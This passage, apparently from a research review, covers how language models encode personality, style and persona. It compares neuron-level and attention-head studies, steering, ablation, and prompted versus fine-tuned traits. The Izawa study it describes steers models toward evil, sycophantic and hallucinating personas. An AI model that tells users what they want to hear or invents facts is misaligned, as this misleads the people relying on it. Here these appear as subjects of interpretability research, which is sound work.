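If a neuron represents extraversion, it should respond to extraverted writing about any topic. Wei and colleagues tested this by dividing Deng and colleagues' questions into 30 topics, such as money, sport and dating, and applying the same 10% rule to each. The lists of neurons varied a lot from topic to topic. When they reduced the activation patterns to two dimensions, the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as different traits were from each other.

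Related topics had similar patterns, so the variation isn't just noise. Wei and colleagues interpret it to mean that the model expresses a trait differently in different situations. Many of the selected neurons may also respond to wording. An extravert writing about sport uses different words from one writing about money, and each set of words could activate different neurons.

Wei and colleagues report in their main text that the middle layers contained the most persona neurons for every topic, but in their appendix that the middle and final layers did. Deng and colleagues had earlier used the same rule, model and questions and found the neurons concentrated in deep layers. Perhaps the counts are high from the middle of the network onwards, and each paper describes a different part of that range.

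Wei and colleagues then built an editing method that accounts for the topic. For a new question, it compares the model's activations with the stored pattern for each of the 30 topics and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. It then strengthens each neuron in proportion to the combined weight of the topics that selected it.

This raised the average trait score from 9.43 to 9.59. All of the gain came from openness, which rose from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness fell from 9.64 to 9.36 and conscientiousness from 9.25 to 9.09. On a new set of questions covering all 30 topics equally, the average rose from 9.09 to 9.26.

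The gain may come mainly from favouring neurons that respond to the trait whatever the topic, rather than from matching the situation. The method turns similarity scores between −1 and 1 into weights, and with the published formula no topic can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. In practice, the weights are probably much closer to equal. If they were equal, a neuron selected for all 30 topics would get the full increase, and one selected for a single topic would get a thirtieth of it.

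The matching was also weak for some traits. On agreeableness questions from the original test, the method's top two topics included the one a separate classifier judged correct only 6.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. For openness the figure was 20.6%, so better matching may have contributed to the gain there. Running the method with equal weights would show how much the matching adds.

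### Style neurons

Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) applied a similar idea to style in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*. Text style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style without changing its meaning. They tested six kinds of style, each in both directions: formality, politeness, toxicity, political leaning, authorship (Shakespeare or modern English) and sentiment. This definition of style is broad, since changing a review from negative to positive also changes its meaning.

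They first tried a method that other researchers had designed to find neurons specific to one language. About 25% of the neurons it selected for Chinese and English had overlapped. For texts by Democrats and Republicans, nearly 95% did, so almost all of the selected neurons seemed to respond to political writing in general.

Lai and colleagues therefore used a different rule. They ran texts in both styles through Llama 3 8B, listed the 500 to 10,000 neurons with the highest activations for each style, and removed every neuron that appeared on both lists. The remaining neurons are "style-specific" by construction, because this step leaves some neurons whenever the two lists differ.

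The researchers switched off the polite neurons, by setting them to zero, when the model rewrote a polite sentence as an impolite one. They used a classifier to check whether each result was impolite and GPT-2's perplexity to measure fluency (lower is better).

| Neurons switched off | Rewrites judged impolite | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.80% | 92.34 |
| Polite | 19.37% | 105.12 |
| Impolite | 9.27% | 112.51 |
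| Both | 10.36% | 108.64 |
| Polite, with a new way of choosing words | 23.27% | 83.36 |

Switching off either group made the text less fluent, but only switching off the polite neurons made it ruder. General damage to the model can't easily explain this difference, so the two groups seem to carry some information about style. The effect is small, though. More than 80% of the rewrites still failed, partly because even the unedited model returned 34% of the polite sentences unchanged.

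The last row adds contrastive decoding, which compares word probabilities from the final layer and a slightly earlier one, and favours words whose probability rose between them. This restored fluency and increased the number of impolite rewrites, but similarity in meaning to the original fell from 89.14 to 82.47. Some of that fall is unavoidable when a model stops copying its input, but some is a real loss of meaning. For example, when making text polite, the method turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is polite but changes who opens the window.

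Lai and colleagues also report that removing the shared neurons improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 directions. But their figures without removal are identical to those for the language-neuron method in their main results. The two conditions therefore differ in their whole selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show that removal alone caused the improvement.

### Does activation size favour late layers?

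In the formality and toxicity data, style neurons were much more common in the last few layers, especially the final one, than in earlier layers. Lai and colleagues conclude that the last layers determine style. However, their rule ranks neurons from all layers by raw activation, and they describe no adjustment for differences between layers. If activations are generally larger in late layers, the rule will select mostly late neurons, whether or not they relate to style.

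Removing shared neurons doesn't solve this problem. In the invented example below, a neuron is included in a list only if its activation is at least 5.

| Neuron | Polite text | Impolite text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | on neither list |
| Layer 31, first | 8.0 | 7.9 | on both lists, so removed |
| Layer 31, second | 5.1 | 4.9 | counted as a polite neuron |

The neuron in layer 5 is five times as active on polite text, but the rule doesn't select it. The second neuron in layer 31 is almost equally active on both styles, but the rule selects it because its two values happen to fall on either side of the cut-off.

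In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how much scale can change with depth. They gave three models short statements that matched or didn't match a persona. An extravert, for example, would agree with "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" but not with "I am quiet and don't socialize much." They recorded the residual stream at each statement's last token, reduced it to its main dimensions and measured how far apart the two groups were.

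For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the centres of the groups rose from 0.40 in layer 1 to 27.57 in layer 31. The silhouette score, which compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. Multiplying every activation by ten would multiply the distance by ten but leave the silhouette score unchanged. So much of the increase in distance probably reflects larger activations, although the groups also became easier to tell apart.

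This evidence applies only indirectly to style neurons. The model rescales the residual stream before each feedforward layer, so a growing stream doesn't by itself make neurons more active. Deng and colleagues also found more neurons in deep layers, using a measure that ignores how far an activation is above zero. So activation size may exaggerate the late peak for style without being its only cause. Ranking neurons within each layer would show how much of the peak remains.

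Lai and colleagues also compared each layer's next-word predictions with the final ones, for a single sentence that the model rewrote formally. The predictions hardly changed until about layer 26, then moved quickly towards the final ones. But the same happened for ordinary words such as "a" and "is", so this timing seems to apply to next-word prediction in general.

### Recognising a trait in a statement

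A method that ignores activation size gives yet another result. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) prompted Llama 3 8B to name the trait measured by each of the 60 items in a personality questionnaire. For each neuron, they ranked the items by its activation at the last token of the prompt. A neuron scored highly for extraversion if the 12 extraversion items came near the top of its ranking.

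Each neuron's score was its average precision. If two extraversion items ranked first and third, the precision would be 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, for an average of 0.83. Only the order of the items matters, so a neuron in a layer with large activations has no advantage.

The top 1,000 neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Agreeableness neurons were already common in the earliest layers. Linear probes on the residual stream were also accurate in early layers, and their accuracy levelled off about a fifth of the way through each model.

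These neurons respond to the subject of a statement more than to a personality. The questionnaire measures extraversion with items about both quiet and outgoing people, all with the same label. A neuron could therefore rank highly by responding to any mention of sociability. Deng and colleagues compared extraverts with introverts, which would cancel out much of such a neuron's response.

Harada and Hamada then edited neurons to make the model misidentify one trait as another. They raised the neurons for the target trait to about their highest normal values and lowered those for the correct trait to about their lowest. Editing the top 30% of neurons in layer 16, about 4,300 for each trait, switched a probe's prediction to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The probe read the residual stream at the same layer, so such a large edit was almost bound to affect its predictions.

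The model's own answer was much harder to change. Editing only layer 16 almost never made it name the target trait. Editing 30% of the neurons throughout the model succeeded at most about half the time, and the model often named extraversion when the target was another trait. So thousands of neurons in one layer could carry enough information to change a probe's prediction without controlling the model's answer.

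Cintas and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest differences between personas in later layers, 20 to 31. Harada and Hamada suggest that their own task involves recognising a trait, which can happen early, while work on personas concerns how a model behaves when it writes. But that can't explain the difference from Cintas and colleagues, whose models also read statements without generating any text.

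The differences in prompts and labels are more likely explanations. Harada and Hamada gave the model an instruction and asked it to tell five traits apart, while Cintas and colleagues presented bare statements and separated those that fit a persona from those that didn't. In emotion research, adding a short instruction moved the peak from an early layer to a late one. The choice of measure also matters, because a probe can succeed in an early layer where the distance between groups is still tiny.

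Research on other models mostly points to later layers. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used descriptions of characters with known Big Five scores to find trait directions in Llama 3.3 70B. These directions separated adjectives for high and low levels of a trait best in the middle to late layers. Adding the directions changed the model's answers to questionnaires, but other information in the prompt could easily override the effect.

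In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan studied eight personas in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders and graphs of how those features influence the output. Pairs of personas shared an average of 21.3% of their features, and each persona had between 620 and 1,369 features of its own. These unique features were concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26 layers, and amplifying them changed the model's replies.

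Murugan concludes that personas are high-level programs built on top of basic language processing. But the same result could arise if features near the output promote each persona's typical words. A pirate and a lawyer use different words, so those features would differ even if both personas had formed much earlier.

### Why late neurons are compatible with early persona processing

The table compares what the five studies of Llama 3 8B recorded.

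| Study | Text | Where they recorded | Measure | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Answers written in character | Every generated token | How often a neuron is active | Deep |
| Wei and colleagues | The same, divided by topic | Every generated token | How often a neuron is active | Middle, or middle and final |
| Lai and colleagues | Texts in two styles | Tokens the model reads | Raw activation | Last few |
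| Harada and Hamada | Questionnaire items | Last token of the prompt | Order of activations | 6–11 and 16–19 |
| Cintas and colleagues | Statements about oneself | Last token of the statement | Distance in the residual stream | 20–31 |

Suppose a prompt begins "You are an extraverted person" and the model writes a 100-token answer. Deng and colleagues' count covers only those 100 tokens, so it misses anything the first feedforward layer does at the word "extraverted". An early neuron could be essential at that word and still have a $\delta$ of zero.

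The patching results suggested a path from early feedforward layers through middle attention layers to late feedforward layers. If so, searching the answer for neurons would find only the late ones, and patching the persona word would find only the early layers.

This experiment also can't separate two kinds of information that neurons receive while the model writes its answer. At the last token of the prompt, any difference between the characters must have come through attention. Once the extravert has written "Absolutely!" and the introvert "Perhaps", feedforward layers can also respond directly to the different words.

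Placing the same fixed answer after both character descriptions would show whether a neuron responds to the description or to the model's own wording. The researchers would record the neurons while the model reads that answer. Because the words are identical, any neuron whose activity still differed between the characters would have to be responding to the description, through attention. Neurons that stopped differing would have been responding to the model's own wording.

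### What a search of neurons can't reveal about attention

Deng, Wei, Lai, Harada and their colleagues searched only feedforward layers, as did the researchers who looked for emotion neurons, so their results can't show that feedforward layers encode personality or style more than attention does. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that they didn't test attention. Cintas and colleagues measured the residual stream, so their result isn't evidence for one kind of layer over the other.

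Changing a model's persona or style by editing neurons doesn't show that feedforward layers encode it before attention does. When researchers strengthen neurons in layer 10, for example, attention heads in every later layer receive a changed residual stream and may attend to different words, so part of the effect could come from attention. In an unedited model, an attention head could also activate these neurons by bringing in the persona description.

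To measure attention's share, researchers could edit the neurons while holding every attention layer's output at its value from an unedited run on the same text. Any remaining shift towards extraverted words would come from the feedforward layers alone. The reverse experiment would hold the selected neurons at their neutral values while letting attention respond to the persona description. If the model still wrote like an extravert, those neurons would be enough to produce the trait but not necessary for it. Researchers would then have to search other neurons and attention heads, including the few "style modulation heads" that later work links to persona.

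## Could a few attention heads be the source of persona instead?

In two common chat models, three of each model's hundreds of attention heads, all in a single layer, seem to control how strongly the model plays a persona. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) presented this result in *Steering at the Source* at the machine-learning conference ICML and named the heads style modulation heads. If these three heads produce the model's personas, the early feedforward layers would have a smaller role than Poonia and Jain gave them.

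The experiments covered six personas in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three concern safety: evil, sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucinating (inventing facts instead of admitting uncertainty). The others are humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects every effort to fail.

Each persona had five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair written to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. The first began, for example, "You are a Humorous assistant", and the second began "You are a helpful assistant". The model answered 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gave 200 replies per persona.

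### The layer where the direction turns

From these replies, the researchers calculated a trait vector, the difference between two averages:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{N} x$$

Here $x$ is an activation averaged over all tokens of one reply, $T$ is the set of replies written in character, and $N$ is the set of neutral replies. Earlier work usually took such "persona vectors" from the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues also took them at the input and output of every attention layer and every feedforward layer to see what each layer added.

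Cosine similarity between layers showed that the trait vector's direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers. It then turned sharply after attention layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and attention layer 14 of 32 in Llama, and stayed almost constant to the end of the network.

A sharp turn means one layer adds a lot in a new direction. Suppose the trait vector so far is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 3). The sum is (1, 3), and its similarity to the old vector is only 0.32. If the next layer adds (1, 0), the sum becomes (2, 3), which has a similarity of 0.96 to (1, 3). That addition was as large as the original vector, yet the direction barely changed. So a stable direction after layer 20 doesn't mean later layers add nothing about the persona.

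The sharp change in the trait direction might also have come from a general change in how the model processes text at that depth. As a control, the researchers averaged the activations from replies to 1,000 ordinary questions. In Llama, this average didn't change sharply at the layers where the trait direction did. In Qwen, the two patterns looked somewhat alike, but the change was more pronounced in the trait direction.

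Below the turn, neighbouring attention and feedforward layers wrote trait vectors that pointed in opposite directions. Above it, the vectors were roughly perpendicular. The feedforward layers below the turn therefore respond to the persona at the reply tokens, but they partly cancel what attention adds there.

The researchers then tested steering. While the model replied under neutral prompts, they added each layer's own trait vector, multiplied by 2.5, to that layer's output, one layer at a time. Steering attention layer 20 in Qwen and attention layer 14 in Llama raised the trait substantially, except that layer 19 worked best for hallucination in Qwen. Steering the output of any feedforward layer had little effect.

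This test doesn't compare the layers fairly. Each push was 2.5 times the layer's own vector, so layers with shorter vectors got smaller pushes. Feedforward layers may write trait directions that later layers don't use, or they may write useful directions in small amounts at each depth. Pushes of equal length would distinguish these possibilities.

### How three heads stood out

An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write. To divide the layer's trait vector among them, Izawa and colleagues gave head $i$ a contribution score:

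$$s_i = \big\langle\, f(o_i)\,W_i,\; f(\mathrm{MHA}) \,\big\rangle$$

In this formula, $o_i$ is the head's raw output and $W_i$ is the block of weights that converts it into a residual-stream vector. The trait vector of the whole attention layer is $f(\mathrm{MHA})$, and the angle brackets mean a dot product. Averages and differences preserve sums, so the heads' trait vectors add up to the layer's vector, and their scores add up to its squared length. The invented layer below has four heads and two-dimensional outputs.

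| Head | Trait vector it writes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 12 |
| B | (2, −1) | 8 |
| C | (−1, 2) | −4 |
| D | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Whole layer | (4, 0) | 16 |

Head D's output is almost as large as head B's, but it is perpendicular to the total, so head D scores zero. Head C's output opposes the total, so its score is negative.

In the real models, heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20 had high scores for every persona, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. Cosine similarity picked out the same heads as the dot product, so their high scores aren't just due to large outputs. Steering any one of them at a strength of 7.5 raised the trait, and the most effective head varied with the persona.

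Counting three heads overstates their independence. Both models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Heads 3 and 5 in Qwen share a group, and heads 30 and 32 in Llama probably do too. The heads in each pair read the same content from a given token, but they can attend to different tokens and write the result in different directions.

All the neutral prompts also begin with "You are a helpful assistant", so the six trait vectors may share a component for moving away from the default assistant. That would help explain why the same heads ranked highly for every persona. A shared component can't be the whole explanation, because adding the humour vector at these heads made replies funnier and adding the "loser" vector made them more defeatist. Calculating a vector between two characters, such as humorous and passionate, would remove whatever the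 shared baseline contributes.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the model relies on these heads to follow a persona prompt, the researchers took the prompts that asked for a trait and set selected heads to zero at every token of the prompt and the reply. In Qwen, they started with the high-scoring heads of layer 20, then added those of layer 15 and finally those of layer 19.

The trait score fell sharply. Zeroing random heads had no such effect, and neither did zeroing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had done little. Coherence and accuracy on MMLU stayed stable throughout. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, held up while the ablation covered layers 20 and 15. Llama showed the same pattern.

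These results are the best evidence that a few attention heads are the source of persona, since they show that the model needs those heads to produce a persona from an ordinary prompt. But the ablation covered three layers, which fits poorly with the idea that persona arises in a single one. The experiment also didn't zero the feedforward neurons that contribute most to the trait vector in those layers, so it doesn't show whether the model needs them too.

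### Five places to steer

Izawa and colleagues looked for the source of persona because strong steering often ruins a model's text. In one example, they prompted Qwen to be funny and asked it how to recycle household items. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the reply 87.9 out of 100 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. After they steered the residual stream towards humour at a strength of 2.5, the reply broke down into repetitions of "like" and "no" and scored 55.9 for humour and 0.3 for coherence.

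Standard benchmarks largely missed this kind of collapse. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its normal level for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the writing had become incoherent. The judge's scores are reasonably trustworthy. Three people agreed with the judge on about 92% of comparisons for both the trait and coherence, although each comparison paired a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one.

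The researchers compared five places to add a trait vector. For each place, they found the highest trait score achievable at every coherence level from 80 upwards, then averaged those scores. The table shows three of the cases in which they amplified a trait under neutral prompts.

| Where they added the vector | Humorous, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feedforward layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
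| Residual stream after the attention layer | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the attention layer | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| The three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| The three heads and heads that oppose them | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

The last row adds heads with negative scores. The researchers thought these heads might keep the text coherent by limiting the style, but including them usually made the results worse.

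They also tried to suppress traits that the prompt had asked for, and here a higher score evidently means stronger suppression. The heads often had a large advantage. For hallucination in Llama, the three heads scored 91.2, compared with 55.8 for the whole attention output and 50.5 for the residual stream after attention.

Across both conditions and all six personas, the selected heads scored best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where the residual stream after attention scored best and the heads came second. The exception in Qwen was apparently amplifying evil.

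The exceptions depend partly on how the score works. With an alternative version of the score, the heads ranked first in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 10 of 12 in Llama, where the exceptions were amplifying hallucination and amplifying "loser". With that version, no site made either model more than slightly evil while its text stayed coherent. The highest score was 6.1 out of 100, so a ranking of sites for evil compares methods that all mostly failed.

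The side effects also differed when the researchers amplified harmful personas. Steering the residual stream then sometimes preserved MMLU and IFEval scores better than steering the heads did. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful replies involve more than style and depend on circuits that overlap with those for reasoning and instruction following.

### The same stream, a different vector

The comparison is less about location than it appears. Qwen and Llama add the attention output to the residual stream without further processing, so steering a head by a fixed vector is exactly the same as multiplying that vector by the head's output weights and adding the result to the residual stream after attention.

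In the toy layer above, steering heads A and B at strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha \times (5, 0)$ to the stream, and steering the whole layer adds $\alpha \times (4, 0)$ at the same point. In the real models, which have thousands of dimensions, the two vectors would also differ in direction. Three of the five interventions in the table differ from the one in the second row (the residual stream after attention) only in which vector they add.

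The vector these three heads write changes the trait with less damage than the other vectors do, which fits the researchers' explanation that the residual stream's own trait vector contains unrelated material. But this doesn't show that the residual stream is a bad place to steer, because later layers receive the same input whether the vector comes through the heads or is added to the stream directly.

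None of the five sites is the output of a feedforward layer. The residual stream after the feedforward layer, which performed worst in most cases, contains everything earlier layers have added, including the attention heads' output, so its poor score is not evidence against feedforward layers. The only direct evidence about feedforward output comes from the earlier test that pushed one layer at a time.

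### Larger and differently built models

Izawa and colleagues repeated the search in two other models, and the results were less clear. In Gemma 3 12B, the trait direction turned sharply at several layers, which varied by trait. Steering the attention output worked in at least six of them (18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28). Within layer 24, heads 7 and 8 had the highest contribution scores, and steering heads 2, 7 and 8 raised the traits.

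Qwen3 30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feedforward layer contains many separate networks and each token uses only a few of them. It had no sharp turn. Steering attention layers 27, 32 and 39 worked, but the best layer differed between traits. Steering heads 10 and 22 had the largest effects, which the contribution scores only partly predicted.

Both models still contain heads with a strong effect on persona, but the heads aren't concentrated in one layer. The shortcut for finding them didn't work in these models either, because the geometry of the trait vectors didn't clearly identify one layer. Only steering at each layer showed which layers mattered.

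Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread a function over more layers, and that differences in architecture may also contribute. Gemma 3 12B is only 1.5 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. Testing a larger model from the Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 family would change the size while keeping the design mostly the same.

### What an average over the reply leaves out

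The trait vectors, like the neuron counts in the personality studies, cover only the tokens of the reply, so they miss anything a layer does at the word "Evil" in the prompt. Poonia and Jain found the first feedforward layer's effect at that kind of word. Both findings could be correct, because a feedforward layer could process the persona word in the prompt and attention heads could later bring the result into the reply.

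As in those studies, any trace of the persona at the start of the reply must have come through attention. Later in the reply, early layers can also respond directly to the reply's own words, so the gradual change in the trait direction through those layers may partly reflect differences in vocabulary.

Izawa and colleagues write on their conference poster that "only 2-3 heads create persona/style information". "Create" is a strong word here. An attention head's weights can add associations, as in the factual-recall work, but the head works on information from the token embeddings and all the layers below it, including the feedforward layers.

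The ablation can't show whether the heads create a persona or transmit it, because removing either the source or the only route from it would make the trait disappear. It also zeroed the heads at both the prompt and reply tokens, so it doesn't show at which of these the heads affect the persona.

A patching experiment could connect the two accounts. Researchers would run the model with the evil prompt, but replace the first feedforward layer's output at the persona words with its values from a neutral prompt. They would then measure how much the three heads write along the trait direction at the start of the reply. If most of that contribution vanished, the heads would be moving information that the feedforward layer had computed. If it hardly changed, they could be using information from the embeddings or other layers. The prompts in each pair would need the same number of tokens, and most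 existing pairs don't meet that requirement.

The depths of the heads are at least compatible with this sequence. The middle attention layers that Poonia and Jain identified are about 55% to 70% of the way through Llama 3.2 1B. The style modulation heads are about 44% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B and 71% through Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Why neuron edits beat an earlier attention method

Feedforward steering had a weak effect, while the neuron edits by Deng and colleagues succeeded, but the two interventions differed greatly in size. Izawa and colleagues added one average vector to the output of one layer. Deng and colleagues changed about 20,000 neurons across all layers, and their edits were less effective when limited to a single layer. Both results would follow if many feedforward layers each contributed a little to a trait.

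Comparing three heads with 20,000 neurons exaggerates the contrast, because a head is a much larger unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head has about as many weights as 107 feedforward neurons, including its share of the key and value weights, so three heads are about the size of 320 neurons. That is still a small fraction of 20,000, but the neuron study kept every neuron that passed a threshold and didn't look for the smallest set that would work.

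Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, introduced the attention-head method that fell far behind the neuron edits in that study. They designed this method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), to make a model answer a personality questionnaire as one particular person would, in four steps:

1. Give the model statements from a questionnaire that the person has answered, each followed by "Do you agree?" and the answer "Yes" or "No".
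2. Train a probe on each attention head's activations to separate the "Yes" examples from the "No" examples.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes and push each one's output along its probe's direction.
4. Search strengths from 0 to 10 for the one that best matches the person's answers.

PAS did well on its own test, which covered 300 people chosen to represent a set of 307,313. For each of five traits, Zhu and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's answers and the person's on a five-point scale, then added up the five gaps. Llama 3 8B had a total gap of 4.41 with PAS, or about 0.9 points per question, compared with 5.96 when shown examples of the person's answers and 7.45 when fine-tuned on the person's preferences with DPO.

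In the later test, Deng and colleagues wanted long answers that expressed a trait as strongly as possible, whereas PAS is designed to reproduce a real person, whose traits will often be moderate. PAS also selects heads by how well they separate one-word answers. A head can distinguish agreement from disagreement, and so support an accurate probe, without much affecting the tone of a paragraph.

*Steering at the Source* selected its style modulation heads using full replies written in character, much as Deng and colleagues selected their neurons. The heads' strong effect supports the suspicion that PAS did poorly because of which heads it used and how it steered them. But the paper's comparison has the opposite imbalance, since it tested selected heads against the average output of a single feedforward layer.

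Heads and neurons may well be parts of one process. Deng and colleagues plotted one neuron in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B whose activation was mostly positive when the model answered agreeably and mostly negative when it answered disagreeably. Llama 3.1 8B has the same architecture, and its style modulation heads are one layer below, in layer 14. Those heads could supply the signal that such neurons respond to. This is only a guess, since the neuron is a single example and agreeableness was not one of the six personas. Zeroing the heads while recording the agreeableness neurons in the layers above would test it.

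### Three stages instead of one source

Another ICML 2026 paper, *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, studies the internals of models during role-play and describes persona as the product of several steps. According to its lay summary, a model first gathers clues about the requested character, then combines them into a stable "character intention", and finally turns that intention into words.

The summary describes what each stage achieves without identifying which kind of layer performs it. Gathering clues from different parts of a prompt must involve attention. The last stage resembles how late feedforward layers promote words that suit a tone, although attention heads can also make particular words more likely. For the middle stage, the style modulation heads would be good candidates because the trait direction settles once they have written their output, but so would the feedforward layers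 around them.

*Tracing the Persona Circuit* also offers an explanation for why models playing a character drift back to sounding like a generic assistant in long conversations. Often, the model still carries a signal for the requested character, but the signal is too weak to override the model's default behaviour. Strengthening this signal during generation, without retraining, made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning.

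If that explanation is right, the strength of a persona in a reply depends on how well it competes with the assistant character that training built into the weights. A method that finds only the components carrying the prompted character would then miss the ones carrying the assistant character. The trait vectors in *Steering at the Source* can't separate the two, because each is a difference between a character and the helpful assistant. A head could score highly by adding the character, weakening the assistant, or both.

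## Does a trained trait sit in the same place as a prompted one?

The default assistant character comes from training, while most of the traits in the experiments so far came from a prompt. A prompted trait starts as words near the beginning of the text, and the model has to carry their influence forward to its answer. Training changes the weights, so a trained trait can affect every conversation without a persona token. Prompted and trained traits could therefore produce similar replies through different layers.

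Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, compared trained and prompted traits directly. They gave Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B a favourite animal with a system prompt such as "You love ravens. The raven is your favorite animal", and separately by fine-tuning all the model's weights on 600 examples. A third of these examples were answers such as "My favorite animal is the raven", and the rest were the original model's own answers to unrelated tasks.

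Both versions then did tasks that have nothing to do with animals, mainly continuing a list of three-digit numbers. Even there, the trait raised the logit of the animal's name above its value in a neutral version of the model, an increase called the name signal. To find which components carry this signal, Kim and Choi patched in the neutral model's outputs on the same text and measured how much of the signal was left. For the prompted traits, they also used colours, emotions, weather and countries, up to 60 traits in all.

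### The route of a prompted trait

Kim and Choi describe five steps from the prompt to the output:

1. The trait word spreads through the rest of the system prompt.
2. Eight attention heads in the middle layers write information about the trait into the positions of the user's question.
3. These heads and the middle feedforward layers at the same positions form a store, which carries 72% of the name signal in Qwen and 50% in Llama.
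4. Sixteen later heads relay the trait to the positions where the model writes its answer. Kim and Choi traced this step only in Qwen.
5. Feedforward neurons in the last one or two layers raise the logits of particular output tokens.

Replacing only the eight heads left 43% of the name signal in Qwen and 49% in Llama, while replacing random heads left 96% to 100%. So the eight heads account for 57% of the signal in Qwen and 51% in Llama. If the figures for the whole store are comparable, the feedforward layers add about 15 percentage points in Qwen and nothing in Llama.

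The relay heads make up only 1.4% of Qwen's heads, but they have a large effect. When Kim and Choi stopped the model from writing digits, it sometimes wrote the name of its favourite thing instead. Patching the relay heads cut the share of answers containing the name from 9.2% to 1.3% for "raven" and from 48% to 2.9% for "orange". Patching worked much less well for "ice", where the share fell only from 94.6% to 74.8%.

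As a group, these heads barely attend to the trait word. About 90% of their contribution comes from the commas and spaces in the answer, where late feedforward neurons have already written trait-related information. Attention and feedforward layers therefore alternate in processing this information, and which seems to come first depends on where a researcher starts measuring.

A second group of eight late heads, four of which are also relay heads, does read the trait word directly from the prompt. Patching all eight reduced the difference between two traits of the same kind, such as raven and snail, to between 51% and 66% of its normal size, while patching the relay heads left it at 95% to 96%. Kim and Choi conclude that one route carries what the traits have in common and another carries the specific trait. But they report no clean separation in a further test with 16 heads in each group,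 where patching the relay heads reduced both kinds of information by similar amounts.

They don't separate attention from feedforward layers in the first step. An early feedforward layer could still process the word "raven" before attention moves it, as Poonia and Jain found for "good".

### Attention against feedforward layers in the prompted model

The supplementary results compare the two kinds of layer for several parts of the prompted signal, and the answer changes with the part.

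| What Kim and Choi measured | Attention | Feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal, both models | 64–89%, from the later half of the network | spread out; the top ten neurons give 3–8% |
| Change shared by all traits, Qwen | 45% | 55% |
| Change shared by all traits, Llama | about 30% | 70% |
| Love or hate for the target, score | 22.8 to 38.8 | at most 9.7 |
| Information stored at commas and spaces, Qwen, score | 0.07 | 5.34 |
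| Preference for certain numbers, Qwen | not reported | 73%, from the last feedforward layer alone |

Attention contributes most to the name and to whether the prompt expresses love or hate, while feedforward layers contribute most to what the model stores in its own answer and to the numbers it chooses. Which component appears to hold prompted traits therefore depends on what a researcher measures.

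The figures mostly measure which layer writes a signal, so they could attribute the whole effect to a late attention head that copies "raven", even if that head depends on an early feedforward layer.

The measured effect also depends on the patching method. Replacing an attention head's output with its average left 86% to 94% of the effect, while replacing it with the neutral model's output on the same text left 38% to 72%. Studies that replace heads with averages may therefore underestimate attention's role. Kim and Choi used same-text patching for most of their tests.

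### A memory in the late feedforward layers

The fine-tuned models don't need the prompt to express the trait. Replacing the activations at all prompt positions with neutral ones left 86% to 104% of the name signal, because the last layers rebuild it at each position of the answer. But in the prompted models, blocking attention from the answer to the prompt removed 84% of the trait's effect on the output.

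Kim and Choi trace the trained signal mainly to the output weights of late feedforward neurons and describe it as a key-value memory. The key is the pattern of neuron activations in the training context, "favourite animal is the". The value is a push towards the first token of the animal's name, such as "ch" for "chub", a kind of fish.

The way gradient descent works explains how such a memory forms. It changes a weight matrix in proportion to two things: the direction in which the layer's output should move, and the activations that entered the matrix. Let $a_{\text{train}}$ be the neurons' activations in the training context and $u$ the direction that raises the logit of "ch". Then the change to the output weights $W_2$, and its effect in a new context with activations $a$, are roughly

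$$\Delta W_2 = \eta\, u\, a_{\text{train}}^{\top} \qquad\qquad \Delta W_2\, a = \eta\,(a_{\text{train}} \cdot a)\, u$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Every neuron's output vector turns towards "ch", and neurons that were more active in training turn more. In a new context, the push is stronger the more its activations resemble those from training. The optimiser Kim and Choi used also rescales each weight's step, so the real relation is looser than this.

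The table below shows a worked example for a layer with three neurons, using $a_{\text{train}} = (2, 1, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The activations are invented to give roughly the same proportions as the measured results in the last column.

| Context | Activations | Push towards "ch" | Measured rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite-animal answer | (2, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 9.6 |
| Number list | (1, 0.5, 2) | 0.25 | 4.9 to 5.0 |
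| "The capital of France is" | (0.5, 0.4, 3) | 0.14 | 2.7 |

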